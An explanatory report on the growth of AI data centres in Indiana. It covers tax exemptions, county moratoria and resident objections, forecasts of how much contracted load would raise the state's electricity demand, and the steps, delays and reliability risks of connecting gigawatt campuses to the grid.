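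The group calculates that a 1,000 MW customer of Indiana Michigan Power would pay about $493 million a year for electricity. Indiana's sales tax is 7%, so the exemption would save that customer $34.5 million a year, or $1.7 billion over 50 years if rates do not change. The saving on IT hardware is probably much larger. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power needs about $30 billion of hardware, and 7% of that is $2.1 billion. If the operator replaces the hardware every five years, the hardware exemption is worth about twelve times as much as the electricity exemption.

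Amazon's known subsidies in Indiana come to about $8 billion, according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies. That is 11% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the completed New Carlisle campus, a large sum even spread over decades. But a tax exemption alone cannot explain why a company picked Indiana, since the neighbouring states offer one too. Indianapolis Business Journal's *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?* reports, however, that governors or governors-elect in all four bordering states, and in Wisconsin, have paused their exemptions or supported cutting them back. If they follow through, Indiana's exemption will give it a bigger advantage than it did when Amazon chose New Carlisle.

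### How many proposals survive

Citizens Action Coalition had counted 57 data-centre proposals in Indiana by 26 June 2026. Of these, 31 were still proposals, 7 were under construction or operating, and 18 had failed, either because the developer withdrew or because opponents defeated them. (The three figures add up to 56, and Inskeep does not account for the last one.)

So 18 of the 25 proposals with a clear outcome failed. This makes the odds look worse than they are, because a developer can withdraw in a week, while a successful project may spend months between approval and the start of construction. For example, Jasper County's commissioners unanimously approved the Wheatfield project in June, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Jasper County approves $7B Amazon Web Services data center project* (2026), but Amazon did not break ground until November. The surviving projects account for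 a much larger share of the megawatts than of the proposals, because they include New Carlisle and Fort Wayne.

A withdrawal does not always end a project, either. When American Tower dropped its rezoning request in Pike Township, Indianapolis, in early 2026, it said it would wait for the city's new zoning rules before considering future projects, Axios reports. In Hancock County, a developer facing opposition withdrew a request to rezone land for unnamed tenants. It planned to work directly with interested companies before making any further zoning request, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Developer withdraws plans for massive Hancock County data center*.

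Other counts differ widely. Cleanview tracks 158 data centres in Indiana, 25 of them operating. Indiana Public Media's *Indiana counties increasingly turn to local restrictions as data center development grows* (2026) cites research that found 38 operating at the start of 2026 and 37 more planned or under construction. These figures include ordinary data centres as well as AI sites, and a campus may be counted once or several times. No official figure exists because no state agency has to track construction, according to WFYI, the Indianapolis public broadcaster.

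### Moratoria and bans

Indiana's counties control most zoning outside the cities, and many have used that power to stop or slow data centres. Some have passed ordinances that allow data centres under set conditions. Others have imposed moratoria, which pause new projects while officials write rules, and a few have banned data centres.

| 2026 | Ordinances | Moratoria | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midyear | 11 | at least 17 | 2 |
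| August | 13 | 24 | 3 |

These figures come from the Environmental Resilience Institute. WFYI's *Nearly a third of Indiana counties have moved to restrict data centers* (2026) reported the first set, and Indiana Public Media reported the second. Citizens Action Coalition counted 13 counties with a moratorium or ban in May and 20 in early July; the institute's August figures add up to 27. *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (Cassel, 2026) reported that more than half of the state's 92 counties had some kind of restriction by late October. That count includes counties that still accept data centres under certain rules.

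Lake County has perhaps the most comprehensive ordinance. It covers noise, distance from neighbours, energy efficiency, water and the eventual removal of the buildings, and sets requirements for the availability of electricity. Wabash County's *Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) is simpler and applies to the "improvement location permits" that a developer needs before building. The town of Merrillville, near Chicago, adopted a one-year pause, and Fortune (2026) quotes its council president on the wish to "evaluate real-world impacts".

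On 1 July, many residents asked the development commission of Marion County, which contains Indianapolis, for a pause. The commission instead voted 5–3 to recommend new zoning rules, but on 19 August it approved a temporary ban. The ban exempts three projects the commission had already approved, so it affects future sites more than those under way.

### Objections and replies

Residents object to the data centres' use of water, electricity and farmland, and to noise, diesel fumes and higher electricity bills. Many also complain of secrecy. Inskeep describes developers using shell companies, project code names and non-disclosure agreements to hide who is building what. In February, more than 200 people from 40 counties came to a community group's hearing at the state library (Mirror Indy, 2026). *Data centers unifying Hoosiers in opposition* (Inskeep, 2026) says that the opposition crosses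 party lines and that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their own community.

The objection about water is stronger at some sites than at others. Citizens Action Coalition says a single AI data centre can use about 1 to 5 million gallons a day on site. In October 2026, Amazon reported using 35 to 40 gallons a minute at New Carlisle, according to ABC57's *Amazon details water and energy usage at New Carlisle data center*. That is at most 58,000 gallons a day, and members of the county's water board said it was less than they had expected. But Inskeep says that Amazon will pump up to 19 billion gallons out of the ground while it builds the campus, about 900 years' worth of use at the reported rate. Meta's Lebanon campus will be able to use up to 8 million gallons a day by 2031.

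Critics also say that data centres create few permanent jobs. In 2024 Indiana Michigan Power expected the data centres coming to its territory to create 0.26 jobs per megawatt, compared with 41 for other industries that had recently opened or expanded there. New Carlisle seems to have done better than that forecast. Inside INdiana Business' *AWS graduates first New Carlisle workforce cohort, reports nearly 1,000 hires* implies about one hire per megawatt of IT power in June 2026, though some of those people may since have left. The other industries still created roughly forty times as many jobs per megawatt.

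Governor Mike Braun has signalled that Indiana needs more data centres for the United States to stay ahead in AI, and the Indiana Chamber of Commerce has welcomed large projects. In February state lawmakers tried to create incentives for cities and towns to approve them. Amazon made a similar offer in October, when *The race our nation can't afford to lose* (Garman, 2026) announced an investment programme for communities with data centres. Garman, the AWS chief executive, compared the build-out to the interstate highways, which he noted taxpayers had paid for entirely.

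### Local consent as a separate limit

A data centre needs both permission to build and electricity, and a project can have one without the other. Google gave up a site in Marion County after residents fought the rezoning. Citizens Action Coalition says Meta's data centre in Jeffersonville, Clark County, will use so much power that any other major development in the area would have to go elsewhere or wait at least five years for new electrical equipment.

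Local opposition has so far done little to slow the largest campuses. If other counties exempt approved projects as Marion County did, most of the sites already under construction can go ahead. Blocking a new project in 2026 would mainly reduce the power added in 2028 or later, because New Carlisle and Jeffersonville took 16 and 28 months from land clearing to first operation. Developers can still look for sites in counties that haven't blocked them, but few places have enough land, a high-voltage line and a gas pipeline close together, and each new moratorium may remove some of them. A federal moratorium, which the Indianapolis congressman André Carson and two colleagues proposed in 2026, would stop developers from moving to another American county.

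Companies can use money to solve some power problems more easily than to win a county vote. A company that cannot get enough electricity from the grid may be able to build its own power plant, but the plant adds to the noise and air pollution that residents already object to.

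## How planned demand compares with Indiana's electricity use

Technology companies have signed, or are about to sign, contracts for enough electricity to raise Indiana's peak demand by about half and its yearly use by almost four-fifths. Those estimates come from Citizens Action Coalition, which wants a pause on new data centres, but the state's official forecasters published a projection of similar size a year earlier. Actual use will probably be lower, because data centres seldom draw all the power their owners reserve, and some planned centres may open late or not at all.

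### Demand without the new campuses

Indiana's official electricity forecasts come from the State Utility Forecasting Group (SUFG), which was created under a 1985 state law and is now at Purdue University. SUFG published its twentieth forecast, *Indiana Electricity Projections* (Phillips, Velástegui and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. In its base scenario, which leaves out the large new data-centre campuses, summer peak demand barely changes, from 19,720 MW in 2024 to 19,485 MW in 2035.

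| | 2007 | 2023 | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer peak (MW) | 20,858 | 19,789 | 19,666 | 19,502 | 19,485 | 22,155 |
| Energy (TWh) | 112.4 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 103.8 | 120.5 |
| Sales to households (TWh) | 35.0 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 34.9 | 38.6 | 46.8 |

The figures from 2025 onwards are forecasts, because SUFG's last complete year of data was 2023. The energy row covers all the electricity that power plants must supply, including the roughly 6% lost in the wires.

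On these figures, Indiana used 12% less electricity in 2025 than in 2007, and its peak has not returned to the 21,729 MW of 2011. SUFG expects incomes and factory output to grow, but also expects average electricity prices to rise by 52% after inflation between 2024 and 2034, which would lead customers to use less electricity. Utilities' efficiency programmes also reduce the peak, by about 120 MW at the start of the forecast and 1,200 MW at the end. In the forecast, growth picks up only in the mid-2030s, when prices level off and electric cars become more common.

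SUFG also modelled a weaker economy with fewer electric cars and a stronger one with more. In 2035 the two scenarios differ by 6.4 TWh, less than the 7.4 TWh a 1 GW campus would use in a year at an 85% load factor. One technology company's decision about one site can therefore affect Indiana's electricity demand more than ten years of stronger or weaker economic growth.

### SUFG's data-centre scenario

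SUFG normally forecasts demand from past relationships between electricity use, prices and economic activity. That doesn't work for AI campuses, because Indiana has so little experience of them. Instead, Phillips and colleagues asked the utilities how much data-centre load they expected, first in spring 2024 and again in May 2025. They then built a separate scenario from the answers:

1. The utilities gave their expected data-centre loads in megawatts, mostly in confidence.
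2. SUFG converted the megawatts into energy with load factors of 90–95%, which mostly came from the utilities too. Where a utility gave none, SUFG assumed 90%.
3. It added the losses in transmission and distribution.
4. It put the results on top of the base scenario, for both energy and peak demand.

Data centres with a capacity of 1,000 MW, running at 90% of it on average, would use 7.9 TWh a year (step 2). With losses at the base scenario's average rate, power plants would have to supply 8.4 TWh.

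SUFG published the statewide totals as charts. Inskeep reads the energy chart as showing an increase of about 90% by 2035, and says AI data centres could use more electricity than all households by 2029. The new data centres would need about 84 TWh in 2035 if the 90% is relative to 2025, or about 93 TWh if it is relative to the base scenario for 2035. At a 90% load factor, that is about 11 or 12 GW of data centres, respectively.

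A State of Indiana planning document describes the same outlook as growth of up to about 3.5% a year through 2043, driven by data centres and manufacturing, compared with 1.03% in the base scenario. Over 19 years, growth of 3.5% a year compounds to a 92% increase. On Inskeep's reading, most of the increase would come in the first ten years, so growth in that period would be faster than the yearly average.

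The scenario depends on the utilities' answers, which SUFG says it cannot check. For AES Indiana and CenterPoint, SUFG used even less certain figures from the utilities' slides at public planning meetings, and it estimated CenterPoint's numbers from a chart. It knew of at least six proposed data centres whose developers had already withdrawn. SUFG also did not run the scenario through its model of electricity prices, so the total does not account for how the data centres might change prices and therefore how much electricity other customers use. The total would be somewhat lower than shown if prices rose, and higher if they fell.

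### What the contracts add up to

SUFG relied on what utilities expected in mid-2025. Citizens Action Coalition has since counted the load in companies' contracts with Indiana utilities. Its press release of 30 November 2026, *CAC Publishes New Report on Fossil Fuels Powering Indiana Data Centers*, puts the total at more than 10,300 MW. According to Odendahl (2026), in *'CLIMATE HARM'*, the count covers 11 data centres and 10 contracts, but the companies have yet to finalise some of the contracts.

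The group's two percentages come from a short calculation:

1. The data centres will draw 10,315 MW by 2032 or sooner. Indiana's peak in 2025 was 19,700 MW, and 10,315 ÷ 19,700 = 52%.
2. Running all year at full power, 10,315 MW would use 90.4 TWh. At a load factor of 90%, it uses 81.3 TWh.
3. Indiana used 103 TWh in 2025, and 81.3 ÷ 103 = 79%.

The 90% is an assumption. The 79% implies the same figure, because 79% of 103 TWh is 81.4 TWh, which is 90% of the 90.4 TWh maximum.

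The data centres' share is larger for energy than for the peak because they run more steadily than Indiana's other customers. The state's own load factor in 2025 was 103 TWh divided by the 172.6 TWh it would have used at 19,700 MW all year, or 60%. The relationship is:

energy increase = peak increase × (data centres' load factor ÷ state's load factor)

With a load factor of 90% for the data centres and 60% for existing demand, a 52.4% increase in peak demand would raise electricity use by 52.4% × (90 ÷ 60), or 79%. If the load factors were the same, electricity use would also rise by 52%. The new load would raise the state's load factor to about 70%, so its power plants and lines would sit idle less often.

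Data centres may run below 90% of capacity. Epoch AI found that large AI sites average 60–80%, which would put the energy increase between 53% and 70%. The peak increase doesn't depend on the load factor, but it assumes that every campus draws its full contracted power on the summer afternoon when demand in the rest of Indiana peaks. Planners have good reason to assume this, because chillers work hardest in hot weather, but the campuses are unlikely to all reach their maximum in the same hour.

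The new load and the baseline may also overlap slightly. New Carlisle's first seven buildings were running by June 2025, so the state's figures for that year already include their electricity. If Citizens Action Coalition counted the whole campus as new, it double-counted up to about 480 MW, or 5% of its total.

The choice of energy baseline makes little difference. Using SUFG's 2025 figure of 98.9 TWh instead of 103 TWh would raise the 79% to 82%. SUFG expects the rest of Indiana's demand to be almost the same in 2032 as in 2025, so a 2032 baseline would also give similar percentages.

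### More than all the state's households?

Critics of the build-out often say that data centres in Indiana Michigan Power's territory alone will use more electricity than every home in the state. The claim goes back at least to 21 January 2025, when WBOI (2025), a public radio station, quoted Inskeep as saying that these data centres could use more energy in a year than the homes of all 6.8 million people in Indiana. A graphic in Indiana Public Media's *AI data centers threaten to derail climate progress in Indiana* (2026) gives the figure behind the claim, Indiana Michigan Power's estimate that three data centres would need another 34.7 TWh a year.

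That number seems to come from a forecast of power demand. Canary Media's *Indiana advocates press for data center pause amid rising energy demand* reports that a consultant for the utility told regulators the utility's Indiana load would grow by 4.4 GW by 2030, largely because of data centres. At a 90% load factor, 4.4 GW of load would use 34.7 TWh a year.

Indiana's households used about 33.3 TWh in 2025 by SUFG's figures, so the claim is correct by a margin of 4%. SUFG expects households to use 34.9 TWh in 2030, which would make the two amounts about equal. Even against the 2025 figure, the claim is wrong if the load factor is below 86%, or if other customers account for more than a small part of the 4.4 GW. Thiele's *Utility I&M wants to fast-track energy for AI data centers* makes a safer comparison, only with the households that Indiana Michigan Power serves.

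Contracts signed since then have made the statewide claim much easier to defend, as long as it covers data centres served by every utility. In July 2026 Inskeep said that the big technology companies' data centres could use twice as much electricity as all Indiana households by about 2032. The 81.3 TWh from the November count would be 2.4 times household use.

The 34.7 TWh equals 104% of household use but 34% of what all customers used in 2025. Homes use about a third of Indiana's electricity, and factories, shops and offices use most of the rest.

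The New Carlisle campus's electricity demand can look much larger or smaller depending on what it is compared with. The table uses the national average household consumption of 10.6 megawatt-hours a year, the campus's estimated facility power of 1.24 GW today and the 2.2 GW planned.

| | Energy per year | Equivalent households | Share of Indiana household use | Share of all Indiana use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
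| New Carlisle today, 70% load factor | 7.6 TWh | 720,000 | 23% | 7% |
| New Carlisle complete, 70% | 13.5 TWh | 1.3 million | 40% | 13% |
| New Carlisle complete, 90% | 17.3 TWh | 1.6 million | 52% | 17% |
| All 10,315 MW, 90% | 81.3 TWh | 7.7 million | 244% | 79% |

Citizens Action Coalition says on its website that a large data centre can use as much electricity as 730,000 Indiana households, and in Inskeep's presentation it gives a figure of 1.6 million for a very large one. The two figures are consistent if the first is for a 1 GW campus and the second is for a 2.2 GW campus like New Carlisle, with both using an average of 90% of their capacity.

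The contracted data centres would use as much electricity as 7.7 million households, but Indiana has 6.8 million people, so household equivalents are of little use for the state as a whole. The completed New Carlisle campus would add 11% to Indiana's 2025 peak demand.

### How much of the demand will appear

Forecasts often mix three quantities: the power developers request, the power they contract for and the power they use. Requests are the least reliable. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), written for an environmental group, the Southern Environmental Law Center, argues that developers file duplicate requests in several places because each extra request costs little. Utilities have little incentive to question these requests, since they earn a return on what they build. Many of the requests behind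 utilities' forecasts come from developers who have not signed a contract.

London Economics also checked the forecasts against the supply of chips. It added up the data-centre growth that American grid operators and utilities expected from 2025 to 2030, estimated the electricity used per chip, and calculated how many chips the new sites would need. They would need 90% of all the growth in the world's chip supply, although the United States accounted for less than half of demand. London Economics concludes that developers won't build everything they have requested.

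The general argument is sound, but the 90% figure may be out of date. It depends on a forecast of chip production from mid-2025, and Epoch AI has since estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The American share is also disputed, since the United States has 75% of computing performance in the supercomputer data that EPRI cites. A worldwide chip shortage would also affect some sites more than others. The companies with contracts in Indiana include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are among the buyers most likely to get chips.

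Contracts are a more reliable guide to Indiana's future electricity demand than proposals, most of which have no contract. Duke Energy Indiana's forecast is closer to a proposal, because the utility has yet to sign a large-load agreement, although its director of rate administration expects large loads to raise demand substantially (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Indiana requests $431M rate hike for coal plants, grid upgrades*). If Duke signs one, the statewide total will rise above 10,315 MW, and Citizens Action Coalition is tracking dozens of other proposals that could raise it further.

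A company can sometimes reduce its planned demand even after signing a contract. Under a 15-year contract that NIPSCO proposed for Amazon, the company's load would start in January 2027 and rise in steps to as much as 2,400 MW by the end of 2032 (Yussman, 2026). Amazon could cut that total once, by 1,200 MW, if it did so by March 2029. If the load rose evenly, Amazon would be using about 900 MW by that deadline, so it could halve its commitment without switching anything off. That cut alone would lower the increase in statewide peak demand from 52% to 46%.

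Data centres also take time to fill. David Porter of EPRI told Indiana Public Media that a site can take up to four years to become fully operational, because the computers arrive well after the steel and concrete. New Carlisle was faster, with about 500,000 chips running twenty months after clearing began. An AI company short of computing power has a strong reason to fill each building quickly, so slow ramp-up is probably a weaker reason to doubt the planned demand at the AI campuses than at ordinary data centres.

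The effect of these doubts is easy to calculate from the 10,315 MW total:

| Assumption for 2032 | Added to peak | Added to yearly energy |
|---|---|---|
| All contracted power, 90% load factor | 52% | 79% |
| All contracted power, 70% | 52% | 61% |
| Amazon cuts 1,200 MW, 90% | 46% | 70% |
| Three-quarters of contracted power, 70% | 39% | 46% |
| Half of contracted power, 70% | 26% | 31% |

Even the demand in the bottom row, 31.6 TWh a year, is almost as much as all of Indiana's households use. That is a very large change for a state whose demand has not grown in two decades.

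Forecasters' record is another reason for caution. S&P Global's *US National Power Demand Study* (2025) notes that the power industry has over-forecast demand for long periods in the past. SUFG's 2025 base scenario is below its 2023 forecast for most of the next two decades. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report* (2024) estimated that utilities expected about 80 GW of new data-centre load through 2029, while industry specialists' estimates ranged from 10 to 65 GW.

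Texas has the most extreme forecast. In April 2026 its grid operator, ERCOT (2026), filed a preliminary forecast of 367.8 GW of demand by 2032, more than four times its record peak of 85.5 GW. The increase of 282 GW is nearly three times the 100 GW that Ostrovsky expects all American AI data centres to need in 2030. Most of this increase will almost certainly not happen by 2032.

But recent forecasts have erred in both directions. *MISO projects a 35% surge in peak demand* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that MISO's forecast of data-centre load has doubled since 2024. The older over-forecasts are also a poor guide to a load that depends on so few customers. In a forecast for a million households, many of the individual errors cancel out. Indiana's 10,315 MW depends on 10 contracts, so actual demand could be far above or below the forecast.

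MISO expects 8 to 14 GW of data centres to come online in its region in 2026 and 2027. Utility Dive reports that MISO will treat the outcome as a key sign of how quickly demand can grow. MISO warns that later demand depends on AI companies finding ways to make a profit, and that nobody keeps a central record of data-centre projects.

### Comparison with other regions

If the companies use all the contracted power at a 90% load factor, data centres will take 44% of Indiana's electricity in 2032 (81.3 TWh out of 184.3). If they use half the power at a 70% load factor, the share will be 23%. These percentages are lower than those in the table above because the total now includes the data centres' own use.

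Virginia is the only state where data centres use more than 20% of the electricity today, according to Lin (2026) in *Large Load & Grid Flexibility*, a presentation for EPRI. Lin projects that data centres' share in Virginia will reach 39–57% by 2030. Indiana is one of seven other states that could pass 20% by then in EPRI's medium scenario. Lin describes Indiana as an emerging state with little existing capacity, so it would start from a much lower point than Virginia.

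| Region | Data centres' share of electricity, recent | Projected share |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | over 20% | 39–57% in 2030 |
| Indiana | not given | over 20% in 2030 (EPRI); 23–44% in 2032 (from the contracts) |
| MISO region | about 1% in 2026 | 20% in 2030 |
| United States | 4.4% in 2023 | 6.7–12% in 2028 |

American data centres used 60 TWh in 2016 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures quoted in SUFG's forecast. The laboratory expects them to use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Indiana's contracted 81.3 TWh would be almost half of what all American data centres used in 2023.

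Modo Energy's *MISO 2046 load forecast* (2026) puts data-centre use in the MISO region at 9.6 TWh in 2026, out of a total of 678 TWh. MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026) projects that data-centre load will grow by 103% a year through 2030. At that rate, use would reach about 160 TWh in 2030. Projected growth is much slower after that, and data centres would use 266 TWh in 2046, about a quarter of the region's electricity.

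MISO's main scenario has peak demand growing by 2.0% a year, within a range of 1.1% to 3.0%. The peak would rise 35%, from 121 GW in 2025 to about 163 GW in 2035. That is a smaller percentage increase than Indiana's 52%, and it comes three years later. MISO expects most of its data-centre growth in its central region, which includes Indiana, Illinois and Michigan. Its totals exclude Indiana Michigan Power's territory, which includes New Carlisle and Fort Wayne, because that utility belongs to PJM.

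The requests are growing faster still. In 2025, utilities asked MISO for quick reviews of grid projects to serve 9.7 GW of new large loads. By July 2026, that year's requests already totalled 26.4 GW, of which MISO had approved 17.8 GW.

Wisconsin, also in MISO, has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its regulators expect peak demand to rise from 14.2 GW in 2026 to 20 GW in 2032, according to WisBusiness' *Power demand projected to jump 40% in six years* (2026). Three campuses account for 72% of the increase.

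## What it takes to connect a cluster to the grid

Indiana's planned data-centre campuses can't add to electricity demand until utilities connect them to the grid. Building a gigawatt campus takes about two years. Amazon began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024 and had about 1.1 GW of facility power there in March 2026 (910 MW of IT power plus Epoch AI's usual 20% overhead for Amazon). A grid connection that needs new high-voltage equipment can take more than twice as long as building the campus.

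### One request for 1 GW

A company that wants 1 GW at a site near New Carlisle applies to Indiana Michigan Power, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP). *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compares the requirements of seven American utilities and grid operators. AEP asks for a load ramp schedule, which lists the size and timing of each step in the site's demand and the conditions under which the site would disconnect and reconnect. Ameren, a utility in MISO's region, asks for a ten-year forecast.

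Engineers then carry out a load study. They add the new demand to a computer model of the grid at its peak and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They repeat the calculation with one piece of equipment out of service at a time, because the grid has to keep working when any single line or power plant fails.

For example, a substation might have two supply lines that can carry 1,200 MW each, and existing customers who draw 400 MW at the peak. Adding the campus's 1,000 MW would raise the total to 1,400 MW, or 700 MW per line, well within their limits. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 1,400 MW, 200 MW more than it can. The study would therefore show that an upgrade is needed, such as a third line. Until the utility builds it, the campus can have only 800 MW of guaranteed power, although the two lines could carry its full 1,000 MW in almost every hour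 of the year. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a state can have plenty of spare generation but too little grid capacity at the point where a company wants to connect.

The later steps are much the same on every major grid, according to Works in Progress. The customer receives an estimate of the upgrade costs and decides whether to go ahead. If it does, engineers design the physical connection and give a second quote. The customer then signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts the upgrades.

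A third line would also serve other customers, so regulators have to decide how much of it the data centre should pay for. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, preliminarily found that PJM's rules do too little to stop these costs from shifting to other customers. It suggested a standard agreement requiring large customers to bear the costs and risks of the upgrades they need, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

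The utility builds a substation and any new lines the campus needs. The substation's transformers lower the voltage to a level the campus can use, and its switchgear (breakers and switches) isolates equipment when a fault occurs. The campus then takes power in stages. Southern Company, for example, declares a site fully ready only after checking that it can limit how fast its demand changes and cut demand when told to. New Carlisle took nine months to go from its first seven buildings to more than 1 GW.

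### Which step takes longest

The best statistics on the early steps are for power plants, which wait in a separate queue but go through similar studies. Works in Progress reports that for power plant agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. A study alone can be much quicker. In November 2026, PJM proposed to review large loads and power plants together in a single one-year study (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

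Getting equipment can take longer than the study. Kennedy (2026), in *Power Is the First AI Policy*, puts the lead time for transformers at four to five years, up from 24–30 months before the AI build-out. The essay cites no source for these figures and does not distinguish between transformer sizes, so they are only a rough guide. Kennedy adds that China is the largest producer of transformers and switchgear, which makes American supply vulnerable to trade disputes as well as to high demand.

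| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request to signed agreement | 34 months | Median for power plants, 2023 |
| Combined study of loads and power plants | 12 months | PJM's proposal of November 2026 |
| Delivery of transformers | 48–60 months | Kennedy |
| Agreement to operation | about 21 months | Power plants, the difference between two medians |
| First power to 1 GW | 9 months | New Carlisle |

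If the utility orders transformers only after a one-year study, the first power arrives five to six years after the request, and the wait for transformers accounts for at least 80% of that time. A company that applied in December 2026 would wait until at least the end of 2031. With the older transformer lead times, the process would take three to three and a half years, which is still longer than it takes to build the campus.

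The four-year wait for transformers does not delay every site. At New Carlisle, the first seven buildings were running 16 months after site clearing began. The utility may have ordered transformers well in advance, had suitable ones in stock or bought them when lead times were shorter. Where a site needs no new large transformers or long lines, the study and ordinary construction determine how long the grid connection takes, and it can be ready as soon as the buildings are.

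Where the local grid is full, a utility may stop accepting connection requests. Kennedy wrote in June 2026 that AEP Ohio, a sister company of Indiana Michigan Power, had paused all new data-centre connections because its grid could not carry the load. He gives no start date or source, and the pause may have ended. Such a pause affects every developer in the territory, including those willing to pay for their own upgrades.

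### The queue for power plants

By the end of 2025, developers were seeking grid connections for 1,312 GW of American power plants and 749 GW of storage, according to Mughees and colleagues. Most of these projects will never operate. Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. If the same share of the 1,312 GW drops out, about 370 GW will remain.

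Withdrawals are one reason the median wait had reached 55 months by 2023. Grid operators traditionally study requests in the order they arrive, assuming that earlier projects will pay for and build their upgrades. When an earlier project withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. This uncertainty also encourages developers to submit duplicate requests, which lengthen the queue.

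Grid operators now study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal does less damage, and they ask for larger deposits. But a developer that misses a round can lose more than a year. The nuclear company Oklo said that missing PJM's current cycle would delay its 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

This queue matters to data centres because new demand needs new capacity. A campus that reaches 1 GW in 25 months will be ready 30 months before a power plant with the median wait of 55 months, even if both developers start on the same day. Until the plant opens, the region has to serve the campus from existing plants, which shrinks the region's reserve margin.

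Electricity suppliers in the PJM grid region paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to reserve enough generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Works in Progress estimates that the bill would have been 63% lower if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects waiting for five years or more. Despite the higher spending, PJM fell short of its reserve targets and planned an emergency purchase of power supplies for the autumn of 2026. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM postponed the purchase after FERC, concerned about who would pay, approved only part of the plan.

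The two queues also affect each other through the grid model. In the two-line example, a 300 MW power plant beside the campus would reduce the flow on the surviving line to 1,100 MW, so the utility would not need a third line. Separate studies could miss this, because the engineers studying the campus may not count on a plant still waiting in the other queue. PJM's proposed joint review could find such pairings of plant and campus. FERC (2026) has asked all six grid operators it regulates for a way to study power plants that serve large loads at the same site or nearby.

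### Fast swings and sudden disconnections

A large data centre can also disturb the grid by changing its demand too quickly. During training, thousands of chips work in step, and many of them pause together to exchange results or save their progress. Mughees and colleagues report that a site's power can fall within seconds from near its maximum to 20–25% of it, then rise again just as fast. A 1 GW campus with all its chips on one job would drop by 750–800 MW. Southern Company limits changes in demand during normal operation to 20 MW a minute, and at that rate the same drop would take about 40 minutes. On-site batteries can smooth the swings before they reach the grid, and dividing the chips among several jobs would make the swings smaller.

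Smaller, faster variations in demand can also cause trouble. Chips that exchange data every 25–50 milliseconds can make a site's demand pulse 20 to 40 times a second, and electronic equipment on a weak grid may amplify pulses at these frequencies. In northern Virginia, the utility Dominion traced a months-long oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second to a single data-centre campus. Mughees and colleagues simulated a 1 GW data centre on progressively weaker grids. The oscillations took longer to die away, as the damping ratio fell from 0.227 to 0.150, but the system stayed stable in every case that met its operating limits. This suggests that engineers can manage the problem by choosing suitable sites and equipment, and that it does not set a fixed maximum size for a campus.

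The larger worry is that many data centres will disconnect at once. On 10 July 2024, a 230-kilovolt transmission line in northern Virginia short-circuited. Protective equipment normally cuts off a faulty line within a fraction of a second, then may switch it back on several times in case the fault has cleared. If it has not, each attempt makes the voltage dip across the area. Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies that detect these dips and move the servers to batteries and generators.

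Many data centres in the area switched over at nearly the same time. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand across 25–30 substations and about 60 load points, where customers take power from the grid. No operator had asked for the reduction. Generation suddenly exceeded demand, so frequency and voltage briefly rose, as Zahedi and colleagues describe.

If voltage or frequency rises too far after data centres disconnect, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, and the surplus of power can turn into a shortage. Reconnecting the data centres is also risky, because a sudden rise in demand can pull the voltage down again. AEP and Dominion therefore ask customers for plans to reconnect in stages.

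A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,900 MW of data-centre load in northern Virginia switched to backup power after routine faults. That is roughly three times New Carlisle's estimated facility power of 1,240 MW in late 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026) reports that operators had to act quickly to control voltage and frequency. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, called this way of operating "unsustainable" and said it was the third such event in two years. Texas's grid operator counted 26 smaller events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which cryptocurrency sites dropped more than 100 MW.

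In September 2026 PJM proposed "ride-through" standards that would require data centres to stay connected through ordinary faults. The standards would also cover existing sites, with a transition plan for changing their settings. Owners chose those settings to protect expensive equipment and avoid interruptions, so the standards would shift some of the risk from the grid to the owners. But when dozens of neighbouring data centres disconnect at once to protect themselves, they can endanger the grid. As single campuses grow to 1 GW or more, one owner's settings could cause a sudden loss of demand almost as large as the one in July 2024.

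### PJM's plan to connect first and curtail later

On 16 January 2026 PJM's board announced a policy called "connect and manage". Lu and Xu (2026) explain in *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* that, under this kind of policy, a data centre connects before the grid upgrades are complete and accepts curtailment when the grid is under stress. In the two-line example, the campus could take its full gigawatt immediately, as long as it dropped to 800 MW whenever a line failed near the peak.

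PJM's version mainly addressed the shortage of generation. According to RTO Insider, the board's package let new large loads choose between bringing their own generating capacity and accepting curtailment at PJM's request. PJM could curtail the second group before it called on customers who are paid to reduce their use ahead of an emergency. The package also included a faster track for new power plants and better demand forecasts.

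Texas already uses connect and manage for power plants, which is a large part of why they connect faster there than on any other American grid. Works in Progress reports that in other regions, developers accounting for 87% of the capacity in the queue choose the slower, guaranteed service, because plants without it cannot earn payments for being available at peak demand. But for an AI company, years of delay in connecting a data centre could cost far more than a few hours of interrupted power.

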